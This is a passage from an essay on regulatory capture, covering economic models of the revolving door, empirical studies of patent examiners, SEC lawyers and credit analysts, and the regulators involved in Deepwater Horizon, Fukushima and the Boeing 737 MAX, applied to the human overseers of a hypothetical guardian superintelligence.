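If there were only one round, the firm would break its promise once it had its permission, and offer the departing expert no more than he could earn elsewhere. The expert would expect this and report the danger. With many rounds, later experts can see how the firm treated earlier ones. If it once fails to reward a lenient expert, his successors stop hiding evidence for it, so a patient firm keeps its promise.

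De Chiara and Schwarz calculate the largest premium over a normal salary that an expert can believe in:

*δq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *δqη*)

*G* is what the firm gains from permission, *q* is the chance that a product is unsafe, and *η* is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide. *δ* measures the firm's patience, and is close to 1 if the next round matters almost as much as this one. The graphs use a gain of 20, a 50 per cent chance that the product is unsafe, and an 80 per cent chance that the evidence can't be hidden. With these values and a *δ* of 0.9, the largest believable premium is about 2.8.

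That is much less than the 20 the permission is worth, because a product is both unsafe and easy to cover up in only one round out of ten. The firm cannot tell which experts hid something, so it has to pay the premium to everyone who reports no danger, which happens in six rounds out of ten. Hiding evidence also lowers the expert's payoff by 0.5 in these figures, so a bonus of about 2.3 would keep him honest. The firm could offer nearly the whole 20 if a court would enforce the bargain, so its inability to make a binding promise protects the public considerably.

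Bribes don't work in this model because they are secret. Later experts can't know whether the firm paid the last one, so paying does nothing for its reputation. If the firm pays in advance, the expert can keep the money and report the danger anyway. A job, however, is public and legal. The firm can tell a judge that it hired the expert for his skills, and it doesn't have to discuss the matter with him. The overseer of the DNA printer could look up where her predecessors work and draw her own conclusions. Protecting whistleblowers and recording meetings would not help much, since the firm and the overseer might never meet.

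This result holds only if nobody can enforce a secret agreement. When De Chiara and Schwarz allow enforcement, firms choose bribes whenever bribes are cheap enough. They suggest this may be why bribery is common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones. It also means a campaign against one channel can push firms into the other.

The model implies that a government need not close the revolving door to every expert. It could let experts who reported a danger take industry jobs and bar those who reported none. Firms could then no longer offer jobs in return for leniency, but experts who had exposed a danger could still take their knowledge into the industry. In the model, this always beats a complete ban. A bonus works better where former experts are especially valuable to firms, but if bonuses are also expensive, the government may do best to tolerate some capture.

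The proposal would be risky for a guardian's overseers. De Chiara and Schwarz assume that an expert cannot invent evidence, and warn that one who could might threaten to frame a firm. Rulings about new technologies often depend on how much weight someone gives weak evidence, and an overseer who could join the industry only after a ban would have a personal reason to find the DNA printer dangerous. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that a firm may spend too little on safety if that improves its chances of hiring an expert later.

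### Free information

The overseer might also do what the company wants without hoping for any reward from it. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator who must give a political principal an estimate of a firm's costs. She can pay for her own study or use a less accurate one that the firm gives her free. The principal can see that she has delivered an estimate but not how good it is, so she passes on the firm's study and keeps the money she would have spent. The firm benefits because the principal knows less about its costs, even though neither the firm nor the regulator has promised the other anything.

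The firm gives the regulator this information only because she could otherwise investigate. If the principal stopped paying for estimates, the regulator would no longer be a threat and the firm would have no reason to tell her anything. A more capable regulator therefore gets better information from the firm, even if she never uses her own laboratory. For this reason, Agrell and Gautier recommend keeping expertise in the agency.

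The principal has three choices. It can do without a regulator, accept the firm's estimate while allowing for its inaccuracy, or pay the regulator according to results. Suppose a proper study costs the regulator 10 and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the firm's is right 70 per cent of the time. Doing the study raises her chance of being right by 20 percentage points, so a right answer must earn her at least 50 more than a wrong one, since 20 per cent of 50 is 10. If the firm might also bribe her not to investigate, the difference must be larger. The principal may reasonably decide that the better study isn't worth the expense.

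Agrell and Gautier offer examples, though they do not test the model statistically. When OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. A later report to Congress found similar overestimates for cotton dust, lead, ethylene oxide and formaldehyde. It is suspicious that the errors all ran in one direction, but this does not prove that anyone slanted the figures. Engineers acting in good faith can fail to foresee the cheaper methods that firms discover once a rule forces them to look.

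A Swedish case shows how an industry's proposal can still shape the rules after it loses official backing. The government asked the electricity regulator to write service-quality rules for about 180 distributors. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme from the industry's association, which included repayments to customers for power cuts. When parliament again pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's scheme. The amounts may have been fair, but the industry had chosen the starting point, and a regulator who wanted to depart from it would have had to explain why.

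A company can also influence officials by giving them far more than they can read. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wagner (2010) blames American law for encouraging this. Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter what participants send to an agency, so participants are safer sending too much than too little. Courts expect an agency to answer the significant objections it receives, and a company that may want to sue later has good reason to raise every objection it can think of. In a shorter version, Wagner (2011) adds that some of these legal doctrines were meant to keep decisions in the open but have instead helped make many of them incomprehensible to everyone except well-informed insiders.

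Suppose the maker of the DNA printer sends the overseer 60,000 pages of technical analysis. Worried residents who read 40 pages an hour would need 1,500 hours to read it all, about nine months of full-time work for one person, and might miss the hearing. The company would not have hidden anything, and the overseer might sincerely believe that the residents had failed to answer the evidence.

Overwhelming an agency with information is easy to confuse with ordinary participation. Agencies need technical detail, and firms often have the best of it. A submission may be long because the subject is difficult. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, it would count as capture only if the company meant its volume to steer the decision.

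A guardian would partly weaken both kinds of information capture. It could run its own tests at almost no cost, so the overseer would have little reason to rely on the company's results, and it could read the 60,000 pages at once. But the overseer would still have to decide what to ask it. If the company supplied a well-organised list of forty possible misuses, she might tell the guardian to assess those forty. Even if the guardian assessed them all correctly, the list could omit the misuse that mattered. She would also have to say how much risk is acceptable, and the company could be the first to suggest a number.

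### Identity, status and relationships

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak suggested that regulators were more likely to adopt an industry's outlook when they heard it from people they saw as members of their own group, people whose status they respected, or people they knew. An official may not notice these influences and may think she has simply listened to the most sensible person.

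Kwak thought financial regulation was especially open to cultural capture because bankers were rich and admired, their business was difficult to understand, and many regulators had studied or worked alongside them. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators widely shared the bankers' confidence that financial markets could regulate themselves. That is consistent with cultural capture, but many academic economists and politicians with no background in banking believed it too.

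The best-known evidence from inside an agency is a 2009 report on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks. Its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* describes supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and a habit of softening conclusions until everyone could agree on them. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within a few weeks of starting the job.

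Beim's report is valuable because the criticism came from people who did the work, and because the institution had asked for it. But it rests on interviews held after a disaster, when people naturally look for ignored warnings. It also describes two distinct problems. An examiner who trusts a banker because they think alike may be culturally captured. If she keeps quiet because her boss dislikes bad news, the problem is poor management, which could also occur in an agency that has no contact with bankers. The two can reinforce each other, since a boss who defers to bankers will discourage a suspicious examiner, but it is hard to tell from interviews how much each contributed.

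The main objection to the idea of cultural capture is that it looks very much like persuasion. Officials are supposed to listen to arguments, and sometimes the industry is right. A regulator who agrees with engineers after talking to them for five years may have absorbed their prejudices or learned more about engineering. Critics of an agency can be tempted to call its officials captured merely for reaching conclusions they think are wrong. That charge is nearly impossible to refute, because critics can treat an official's sincere belief as evidence of capture.

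Researchers could test whether an interest group's status sways officials by giving them the same memorandum under different names, so that some believe it came from a respected company and others from an unknown campaign group. If officials found the memorandum more convincing under the company's name, status would explain part of its influence. That would not prove capture, since it can be reasonable to trust a source that has been right before. A better design would also vary the evidence. An official who had been persuaded by the evidence should change her mind when it contradicts the company, whereas a captured official would keep finding reasons to agree with the company.

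Intent is also a difficulty, because Carpenter and Moss require the industry to bring capture about through its own efforts. A company that hires an overseer's former teacher to present its case meets that requirement. A conversation about work between two old friends at a wedding probably does not, though it could affect a ruling just as much.

The overseer of the DNA printer might be a biologist who once taught the company's chief scientist. He tells her that the danger of a printed virus is real in theory but that no competent laboratory takes it seriously. The people who disagree are mostly strangers to her, and some write angry letters that get the chemistry wrong. With this in mind, she reads the guardian's report, decides that its worst case is too far-fetched to publish, and permits the machine. A reward of 80 for revealing a danger would make little difference, because she doesn't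 believe she is concealing one.

Her background could also push her the other way. If she had spent her career in a movement to prevent pandemics, she might accept a warning from a former colleague that she would question if it came from anyone else. The company would accuse the movement of capturing her, and the movement would reply that she understood the subject.

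## Does the prospect of an industry job change how officials decide?

When the overseer who rules on the DNA printer leaves office, the company that makes it may want to hire her. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, she goes easy on the company because it rewarded the lenient officials before her. But she might be strict instead if she thinks the company recruits the officials who gave it the most trouble. Research on patent examiners, government lawyers, bank supervisors and credit analysts has found some evidence of both kinds of behaviour.

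### What a firm might be paying for

*The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes former congressman Barney Frank as saying that it goes against human nature for credit-rating analysts to criticise a company and then hope for a job there.

Two economists, Che and Salant, described an opposite incentive in 1995, according to *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014). A law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants to hire someone who knows how the regulator builds a case, so an ambitious official has reason to become good at building them. Even if the work teaches her nothing, winning hard cases shows outsiders her ability, which they have few other ways to judge.

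*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a less flattering version, called "regulatory schooling". An official who plans to sell her knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated ones, because fewer people outside the agency will understand them. The needless complexity then harms the public, even though no official has been lenient. A firm might also hire an official more for her friends in government than for what she knows.

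Each explanation leads to a different prediction:

| What the firm wants | How officials would behave in office | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| A favour | They go easy on likely employers | Officials treated their later employers more gently than other firms |
| Skill | They build strong cases and win them | Officials who left for firms that need the skill had tougher records |
| Knowledge of the rules | They favour complex rules or strict enforcement | More officials leave for industry when enforcement is strict |
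| Contacts | They cultivate colleagues and superiors | Former officials earn less once their contacts lose power |

An official might be strict with fifty firms and lenient with the one she hopes to join. Researchers who compared her whole record with those of colleagues who stayed at the agency would call her tough. They would find the leniency if they compared how she treated different firms.

### Patents for a future employer

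The best evidence of favours comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors usually apply through specialist law firms, which like to recruit former examiners and pay them much more than the office does. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners.

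The office assigns applications almost at random among the examiners who specialise in a technology, so an examiner could not choose to review a favoured firm's strongest applications. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, which averaged 63 per cent overall. The smallest estimate accounts for how lenient each examiner was overall and how often each firm's applications usually succeeded.

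An examiner might still have joined a firm because she admired its applications, and granted them for the same reason. Several further results make this less likely:

- Examiners also favoured other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them. Grant rates for those firms were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher, as one would expect if examiners wanted to please several possible employers.
- They granted more patents to firms near the universities where they had studied before joining the office. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
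- The gap in favour of future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when the private sector was adding many jobs, and 7.4 points in weak years.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which is a common sign of lower quality.

The citations are especially hard to explain by honest admiration, because later inventors should have cited unusually good work more often. The favouritism also seems to have affected how much each patent covered. Examiners normally make an applicant add about 65 words to the shortest main claim, which narrows what the patent protects. They required about 12 to 14 fewer words from firms that later hired them, although errors in the claims data make these figures less reliable.

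Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job. They also caution against treating their results as a case for restricting later employment. Overall, patents granted by examiners who went on to law firms received roughly 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, so a ban might drive away good examiners.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond patents. The examiners were junior employees who mostly decided alone, and their busy supervisors approved nearly everything. Examiners who later went into patent practice handled 7 per cent of the applications, and only some of those came from their future employers, so the favouritism affected a small share of all patents.

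### Lawyers who left the SEC

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting filed between 1990 and 2007, and about 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

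Lawyers who left for law firms had much the same records as the others, apart from higher damages in the cases where the SEC collected any. But those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had noticeably tougher records. An increase in a firm's specialisation in this work, from the middle of the range to the top quarter, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, an increase of about 7 per cent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a similar increase in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

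Perhaps the best lawyers win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that everyone who left should then look tough, including those who joined other kinds of law firm. But the specialist firms may have recruited the best of those who left, so this reply is not decisive. Which explanation is right may not matter much to the public, since either way the lawyers with the best prospects enforced the law most aggressively.

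A larger gap is that no lawyer in the sample joined a firm that he or she had opposed in a case, so the study could not test whether lawyers went easy on their own future employers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann found patent examiners did. The study also looks only at what happens after the SEC files charges. An SEC lawyer could help a company most by letting an investigation drop, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops.

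The researchers tried to get around this by looking at scandals that had received heavy press coverage. The SEC can hardly ignore such a scandal, so a lenient lawyer would have to ask for lighter penalties instead. They found no sign that lawyers did so, but they did find a few signs of favours elsewhere. The SEC collected lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers. Among lawyers bound for specialist firms, those who worked in Washington were less tough on criminal cases. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were also less likely to charge a chief executive. But most similar tests showed nothing, and anyone who runs many tests should expect a few positive results by chance.

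Robert Khuzami, a former director of SEC enforcement, has cited an academic study of SEC lawyers' careers as evidence that the revolving door does not weaken enforcement. POGO, an American group that monitors the government, objects in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that statistics may miss subtler effects. The criticism is fair for dropped investigations, but an effect too subtle to measure cannot support a confident charge of capture. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

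### Bank regulators

Lucca and colleagues studied the flow of workers rather than individual decisions. They collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators, covering some 25 years. They measured strictness by counting severe actions against banks, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, in each state and year.

More regulators left for banking when enforcement was strict, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. Lucca and colleagues take this as evidence for regulatory schooling and against an exchange of favours, since fewer regulators should have left at those times if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. They cite a related finding that state regulators moved into the private sector more often if they had given harsher ratings to the banks they supervised.

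But they also call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", with good reason. Strict enforcement makes banks eager to hire anyone who understands the rules, so the total number of moves could rise even if some of the people who moved had quietly been lenient. CVs also don't record how a particular examiner treated a particular bank.

The CVs do show that regulators found it hard to keep people. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, and people with advanced degrees stayed roughly two years less than others. An agency that banned its staff from later working in banking might therefore have trouble recruiting the people it most needs.

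Another approach is to study the firms that hire former regulators. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives at financial firms between 2001 and 2015 who had once worked for agencies such as the Federal Reserve or the SEC. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry.

In the quarter after the appointment, the part of the firm's share-price volatility that came from its own affairs fell by about 7.5 per cent of the average level, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. Neither change occurred when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former regulators to help them manage risk, possibly because the agency has told them to do so. The changes fit this explanation better than the possibility that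 investors were pleased because they expected gentler treatment from the agency.

They found little evidence that agencies took fewer actions or imposed lower fines in the two years before and after an appointment. Their data cover only public actions, so they conclude that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant". The fall in risk might have happened without the appointment, because a firm may hire a former regulator as part of a decision to become more cautious.

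### Credit analysts in their last year

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Their analysts, like public officials, judge firms that may later employ them. The analysts' work is easier to check than that of officials because several agencies often rate the same borrower.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, used this overlap to look for favours by comparing an analyst's ratings of a future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same firm. Analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which they consider modest. They also doubt that the finding carries over easily to government employees, whose work is not subject to market discipline.

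Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found what looks like the reverse. She linked analysts' careers to their ratings of securitised debt, which investment banks create by bundling loans and selling shares in the bundle. Banks more often hired the analysts whose ratings had been accurate. Kempf then used two separate sources of variation in analysts' chances of getting a job at a bank, and in both cases accuracy improved as those chances rose.

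The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies mostly address different questions. Cornaggia and colleagues studied how analysts treated one particular firm, while Kempf's main results concern the overall quality of their work. According to ProMarket, Kempf's analysts did no worse on average when they rated their future employers, but their ratings of those employers' securities began to deteriorate during their last year at the rating agency Moody's. Analysts may therefore spend years building a reputation for accuracy and then relax their standards once a job offer is close.

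Something similar may happen in government. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen, which found that commissioners regulating American broadcasting who later worked in the industry voted more often in its favour during their last year in office. deHaan and colleagues cite a concern that this research could not properly separate the effect of later jobs from that of party loyalty. They also point out that weaker work in the last year need not be a favour to the industry, because an official has less reason to impress anyone once an employer has seen her record.

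### Friends who lose office

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) isolates the value of contacts, which none of these other studies does, by examining former Senate staff who had become lobbyists. When a senator leaves office, a former aide loses a powerful contact but knows just as much about how the Senate works. If clients were paying for that knowledge, the aide's business should hardly have changed.

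Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent as soon as the senator they were connected to left office, and it did not recover. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* puts the average loss at $177,000. Lobbyists lost more if their senator had been senior or had served on a powerful committee. Senators sometimes leave because their influence is already fading, which could have driven clients away earlier. However, an early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reported the same sharp drop for lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly.

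This is convincing evidence that clients pay for access. It does not show that the aides gave anyone special treatment while they worked in the Senate, or that the lobbyists changed any law. The connection to the senator also explains only part of the lobbyists' revenue, which fell by 24 per cent after the senator left. Some of the rest presumably came from their knowledge and some from other contacts.

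### Why the results differ

Zheng's *The revolving door* describes a growing body of research that finds either no clear capture or tougher regulation by officials who later join industry. The patent study does not fit that description. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) compares the literature and concludes that whether the revolving door is desirable depends on the agency. Comparing the patent office with the SEC suggests some reasons why.

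A future employer can easily see which patent examiners have been lenient, because one person decides each application and every letter about it names the examiner and the law firm. An SEC case involves more than two lawyers on average, and 93 per cent of the cases in the sample ended in a settlement, so a defence firm might struggle to tell which lawyer had been generous. Visibility cannot fully explain why the SEC looks cleaner, though, because a defence firm would certainly notice if the SEC dropped an investigation into its client. Researchers would not notice, so the SEC may look cleaner partly because its most valuable favours would leave no public record.

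The employers also want different things. A law firm that applies for patents benefits when examiners grant them. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC does not pay its clients' fines and may get more business when companies fear the regulator, so it can have reason to hire an official who was a tough opponent. A company that wants a better credit rating for its own debt has less reason to value a strict analyst than a bank does when it needs someone to judge complicated securities. Officials seem to respond to what their likely employers reward, although no study has compared these employers directly.

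It also matters which employers don't hire former officials. An essay in ProMarket looked at lawyers who worked in SEC enforcement in 2015 and found none who had left to do traditional work for shareholders who sue companies. It suggests this may be an example of cultural capture.

An official who hopes to sell access needs powerful colleagues who will take her calls after she leaves office, so she may spend her time on friendships rather than enforcement. Her access loses value when those colleagues leave, whereas her knowledge remains useful until the rules change. A firm that wants access must therefore keep hiring people who left recently, unless officials stay in office for a very long time.

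### The overseers' later employers

Nobody has studied the careers of people who oversee a guardian, so any claim about them is inferred from studies of patent examiners, lawyers and bankers. An overseer's later employer might be a firm that depends on her rulings, but it might also be a state or a foundation. A government that wanted an exemption for its weapons laboratory could make a departing overseer an ambassador. A foundation devoted to preventing pandemics could ask her to run it.

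The overseer of the DNA printer would resemble a patent examiner if she decided alone. The company could tell she had been lenient without reading the guardian's secret report, because it would know she had permitted its machine. Other companies could see this too, and she might go easy on several of them without knowing which would make her an offer.

An overseer of a guardian superintelligence would probably have less reason than an SEC lawyer to impress future employers by being tough. SEC specialists can find work because companies are allowed to fight the SEC in court. If nobody could appeal a guardian's rulings, firms might have no use for someone who knew how to win such a fight. Companies would still pay for advice about which research the guardian permits, and that could tempt overseers to make its instructions more complicated than necessary.

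A foundation might reward toughness even when it doesn't serve the public. In the studies of the SEC, a larger penalty generally counts as a sign of better enforcement, which is reasonable when a company has falsified its accounts. But an overseer who hoped to lead a foundation that feared all DNA printers could ban a harmless printer, and researchers who looked only for leniency would mistake the ban for good oversight.

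A former overseer's contacts might also keep their value longer than a Senate lobbyist's, since a senator can lose an election but a guardian's overseers might serve for decades. If only the overseers could instruct the guardian, a client who wanted access would have nobody else to approach. A former overseer who stayed friendly with her successors could then sell that access for the rest of her career.

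The patent figures give a rough idea, not a forecast, of how much a modest bias could matter. Suppose an overseer would normally approve 63 of every 100 applications from companies she might like to join. With the bias that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, she would approve between 71 and 75. The eight or more extra approvals would be a nuisance for the inventors' competitors if they were patents, but if they were exemptions, they could include one for a machine that prints a lethal virus.

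Companies might also time their applications. If an official's term ended on a known date, they could hold their most doubtful products until her last year, when she would be looking for work. The evidence that officials become more lenient in their last year is thin, but a company would lose little by waiting.

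## What happened at the safety agencies accused of capture?

A patent examiner decides hundreds of applications, so researchers can compare how she treats different law firms. They have much less data on an agency that guards against rare disasters, because it may seem to succeed for thirty years and then fail once, causing enormous harm. The same would be true of a guardian's overseers. Critics have accused three safety agencies of capture: the American regulator of offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima meltdowns, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

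### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. Its staff leased parts of the seabed to oil companies, inspected offshore platforms for safety, and collected the government's share of the revenue. Weak inspection would have benefited the companies, because they paid fines for violations and used the agency's safety awards to attract business.

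The department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported misconduct at the agency in 2008 and 2010. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) summarises the 2008 findings, which mainly concerned a programme that took royalties in oil and gas instead of money and then sold the fuel. Nine employees had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from the industry. Two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts, and one seems to have deliberately hidden his role in a firm that advised oil companies.

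The second investigation covered safety inspectors at the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office, one of five district offices for the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) reports that inspectors there routinely took gifts from oil and gas companies until 2007. Companies paid for lunches, shooting contests and fishing trips, and a manager at one company flew two inspectors to a college football game on a private plane. The head of the office said that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with industry employees all their lives. One inspector wrote in an email that he accepted gifts from good friends whom he "wouldn't write up anyway", though he later denied ever neglecting his duties in return for a gift.

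Another finding is weak evidence that an official went easy on a future employer, because it rests on only four inspections. An inspector who had once worked for Island Operating Company made 47 inspections of platforms where it worked and recorded 16 violations. In June 2008 he began discussing a job with the company. He then inspected four more of its platforms, found no violations, and joined the company that August. If each of the 16 violations came from a separate visit, an inspector whose standards had not changed would still find nothing in four visits about one time in five. If several came from the same visit, four clean visits would be even more likely.

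Investigators also checked 556 files after a source alleged that company staff filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to trace over in ink. They found a few forms with both pencil and ink but could not tell whether anyone had committed fraud. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case.

Prosecutors did convict Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. He had accepted hunting and fishing trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. After one of Rowan's rigs sank in a hurricane, Howard improperly sent the company a letter ordering it to salvage the wreck, apparently because the company had asked him to. The letter seemed essential to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. The agency dismissed Howard in 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to failing to report gifts. The gifts were worth less than a ten-thousandth of the insurance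 money, so a company may be able to win an official's help for far less than the most it could afford to pay, the figure Laffont and Tirole used in their model.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to find the causes, put the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars. Critics alleged that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had failed for years to strengthen its oversight as companies drilled in deeper water. They did not attribute the accident to a single corrupt decision.

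The commission broadly agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Halliburton, Transocean and industry practices blamed for gulf oil spill* (2011) reported that the commission blamed corporate mismanagement, inadequate regulation and a lack of political will. Grossman (2011) quotes the commission's finding that government attempts to increase oversight were "regularly and intensely resisted". According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission also thought the agency had a reason from the start to promote drilling, because it collected the revenue. One of the commission's co-chairmen called the agency "certainly outgunned and possibly captured".

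Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the agency's break-up a month after the explosion. By October 2011, separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety. It is hard to judge from accidents whether the reform has lasted. The old agency operated for 28 years before its one great disaster. If an equally weak successor had such a disaster once every 28 years on average, it would still have a better than even chance of avoiding one from 2010 to 2026.

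### Japan's nuclear regulator and Fukushima

Before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw the safety of Japan's reactors. It was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The electricity companies NISA regulated, including Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), stood to save money if it did not require expensive improvements to old plants.

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power needed to cool its reactors. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission of ten members, including a seismologist, a chemist, doctors and lawyers. After 900 hours of hearings, it concluded that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, amounted to "regulatory capture" (*A manmade accident*, Nuclear Engineering International),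 a term official inquiries seldom use so directly.

The commission's summary, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, reports that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. According to the summary, TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it fought them through the electricity companies' federation and drew out the negotiations.

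However, World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports that the commission also blamed Japanese culture itself and singled out no organisation. If Japanese officials generally deferred to powerful organisations, NISA might have been weak even without lobbying from TEPCO. A later study by a different group, the International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), gives this explanation some support. It found that the government's responses to Fukushima and Covid-19 had the same basic problems of risk assessment, crisis management and leadership, even though different parties were in power. No electricity company was in a position to weaken the Covid-19 response, so TEPCO's lobbying would not explain the problems there.

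Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the industry ministry. In 2024 the new authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first such refusal under the rules written after the accident. A regulator controlled by a utility would be unlikely to do this. A year earlier, though, the authority's commissioners had voted four to one for safety rules that fitted a government plan to let some reactors run for more than 60 years. The four may have been right about the engineering, or they may have given in to pressure, at least some of it from an elected government that wanted more nuclear power.

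### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certifies that a new aircraft is safe before airlines may fly it. The agency does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so American law lets it delegate much of this work to employees of the manufacturer. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX approved quickly because it was competing with a new Airbus. It also wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training.

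The dispute centres on software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month staff investigation, describes a Boeing simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that could have been catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew the result and did not report it to the agency. The FAA approved the aircraft and allowed MCAS to be left out of pilots' manuals.

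The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Faulty sensor readings activated its MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists the investigators' main conclusions, including flawed technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's leaders and insufficient oversight by the FAA. The House staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request.

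Krisher (2020) notes in *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures* that the staff worked for a committee that Democrats controlled. Democrats had a political interest in criticising the FAA under a Republican president. But the FAA had approved much of the design before he took office, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

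A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act for it. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, mainly blamed Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers, but also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had been ineffective.

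The accident suggests that the FAA still relied too heavily on Boeing to find its own mistakes. It does not prove that the reform failed, since the 2020 law mainly dealt with how the FAA approves designs and the missing bolts were a manufacturing fault. The agency limited Boeing's production and kept its own inspectors in charge of the final checks on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing do some of those checks again. The FAA may have had good reason to trust Boeing more by then, but doing the checks itself had also burdened its limited staff, and governments delegate such checks to avoid that burden.

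### Do the three cases meet the standard of proof?

Carpenter and Moss compare people who carelessly allege capture to a detective who learns that a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court would convict him on that evidence. One of their examples is the oil regulator, whose inspectors went to parties with the industry and which overlooked the risk of a major spill. Capture is plausible, but somebody still has to show that the first fact explains the second.

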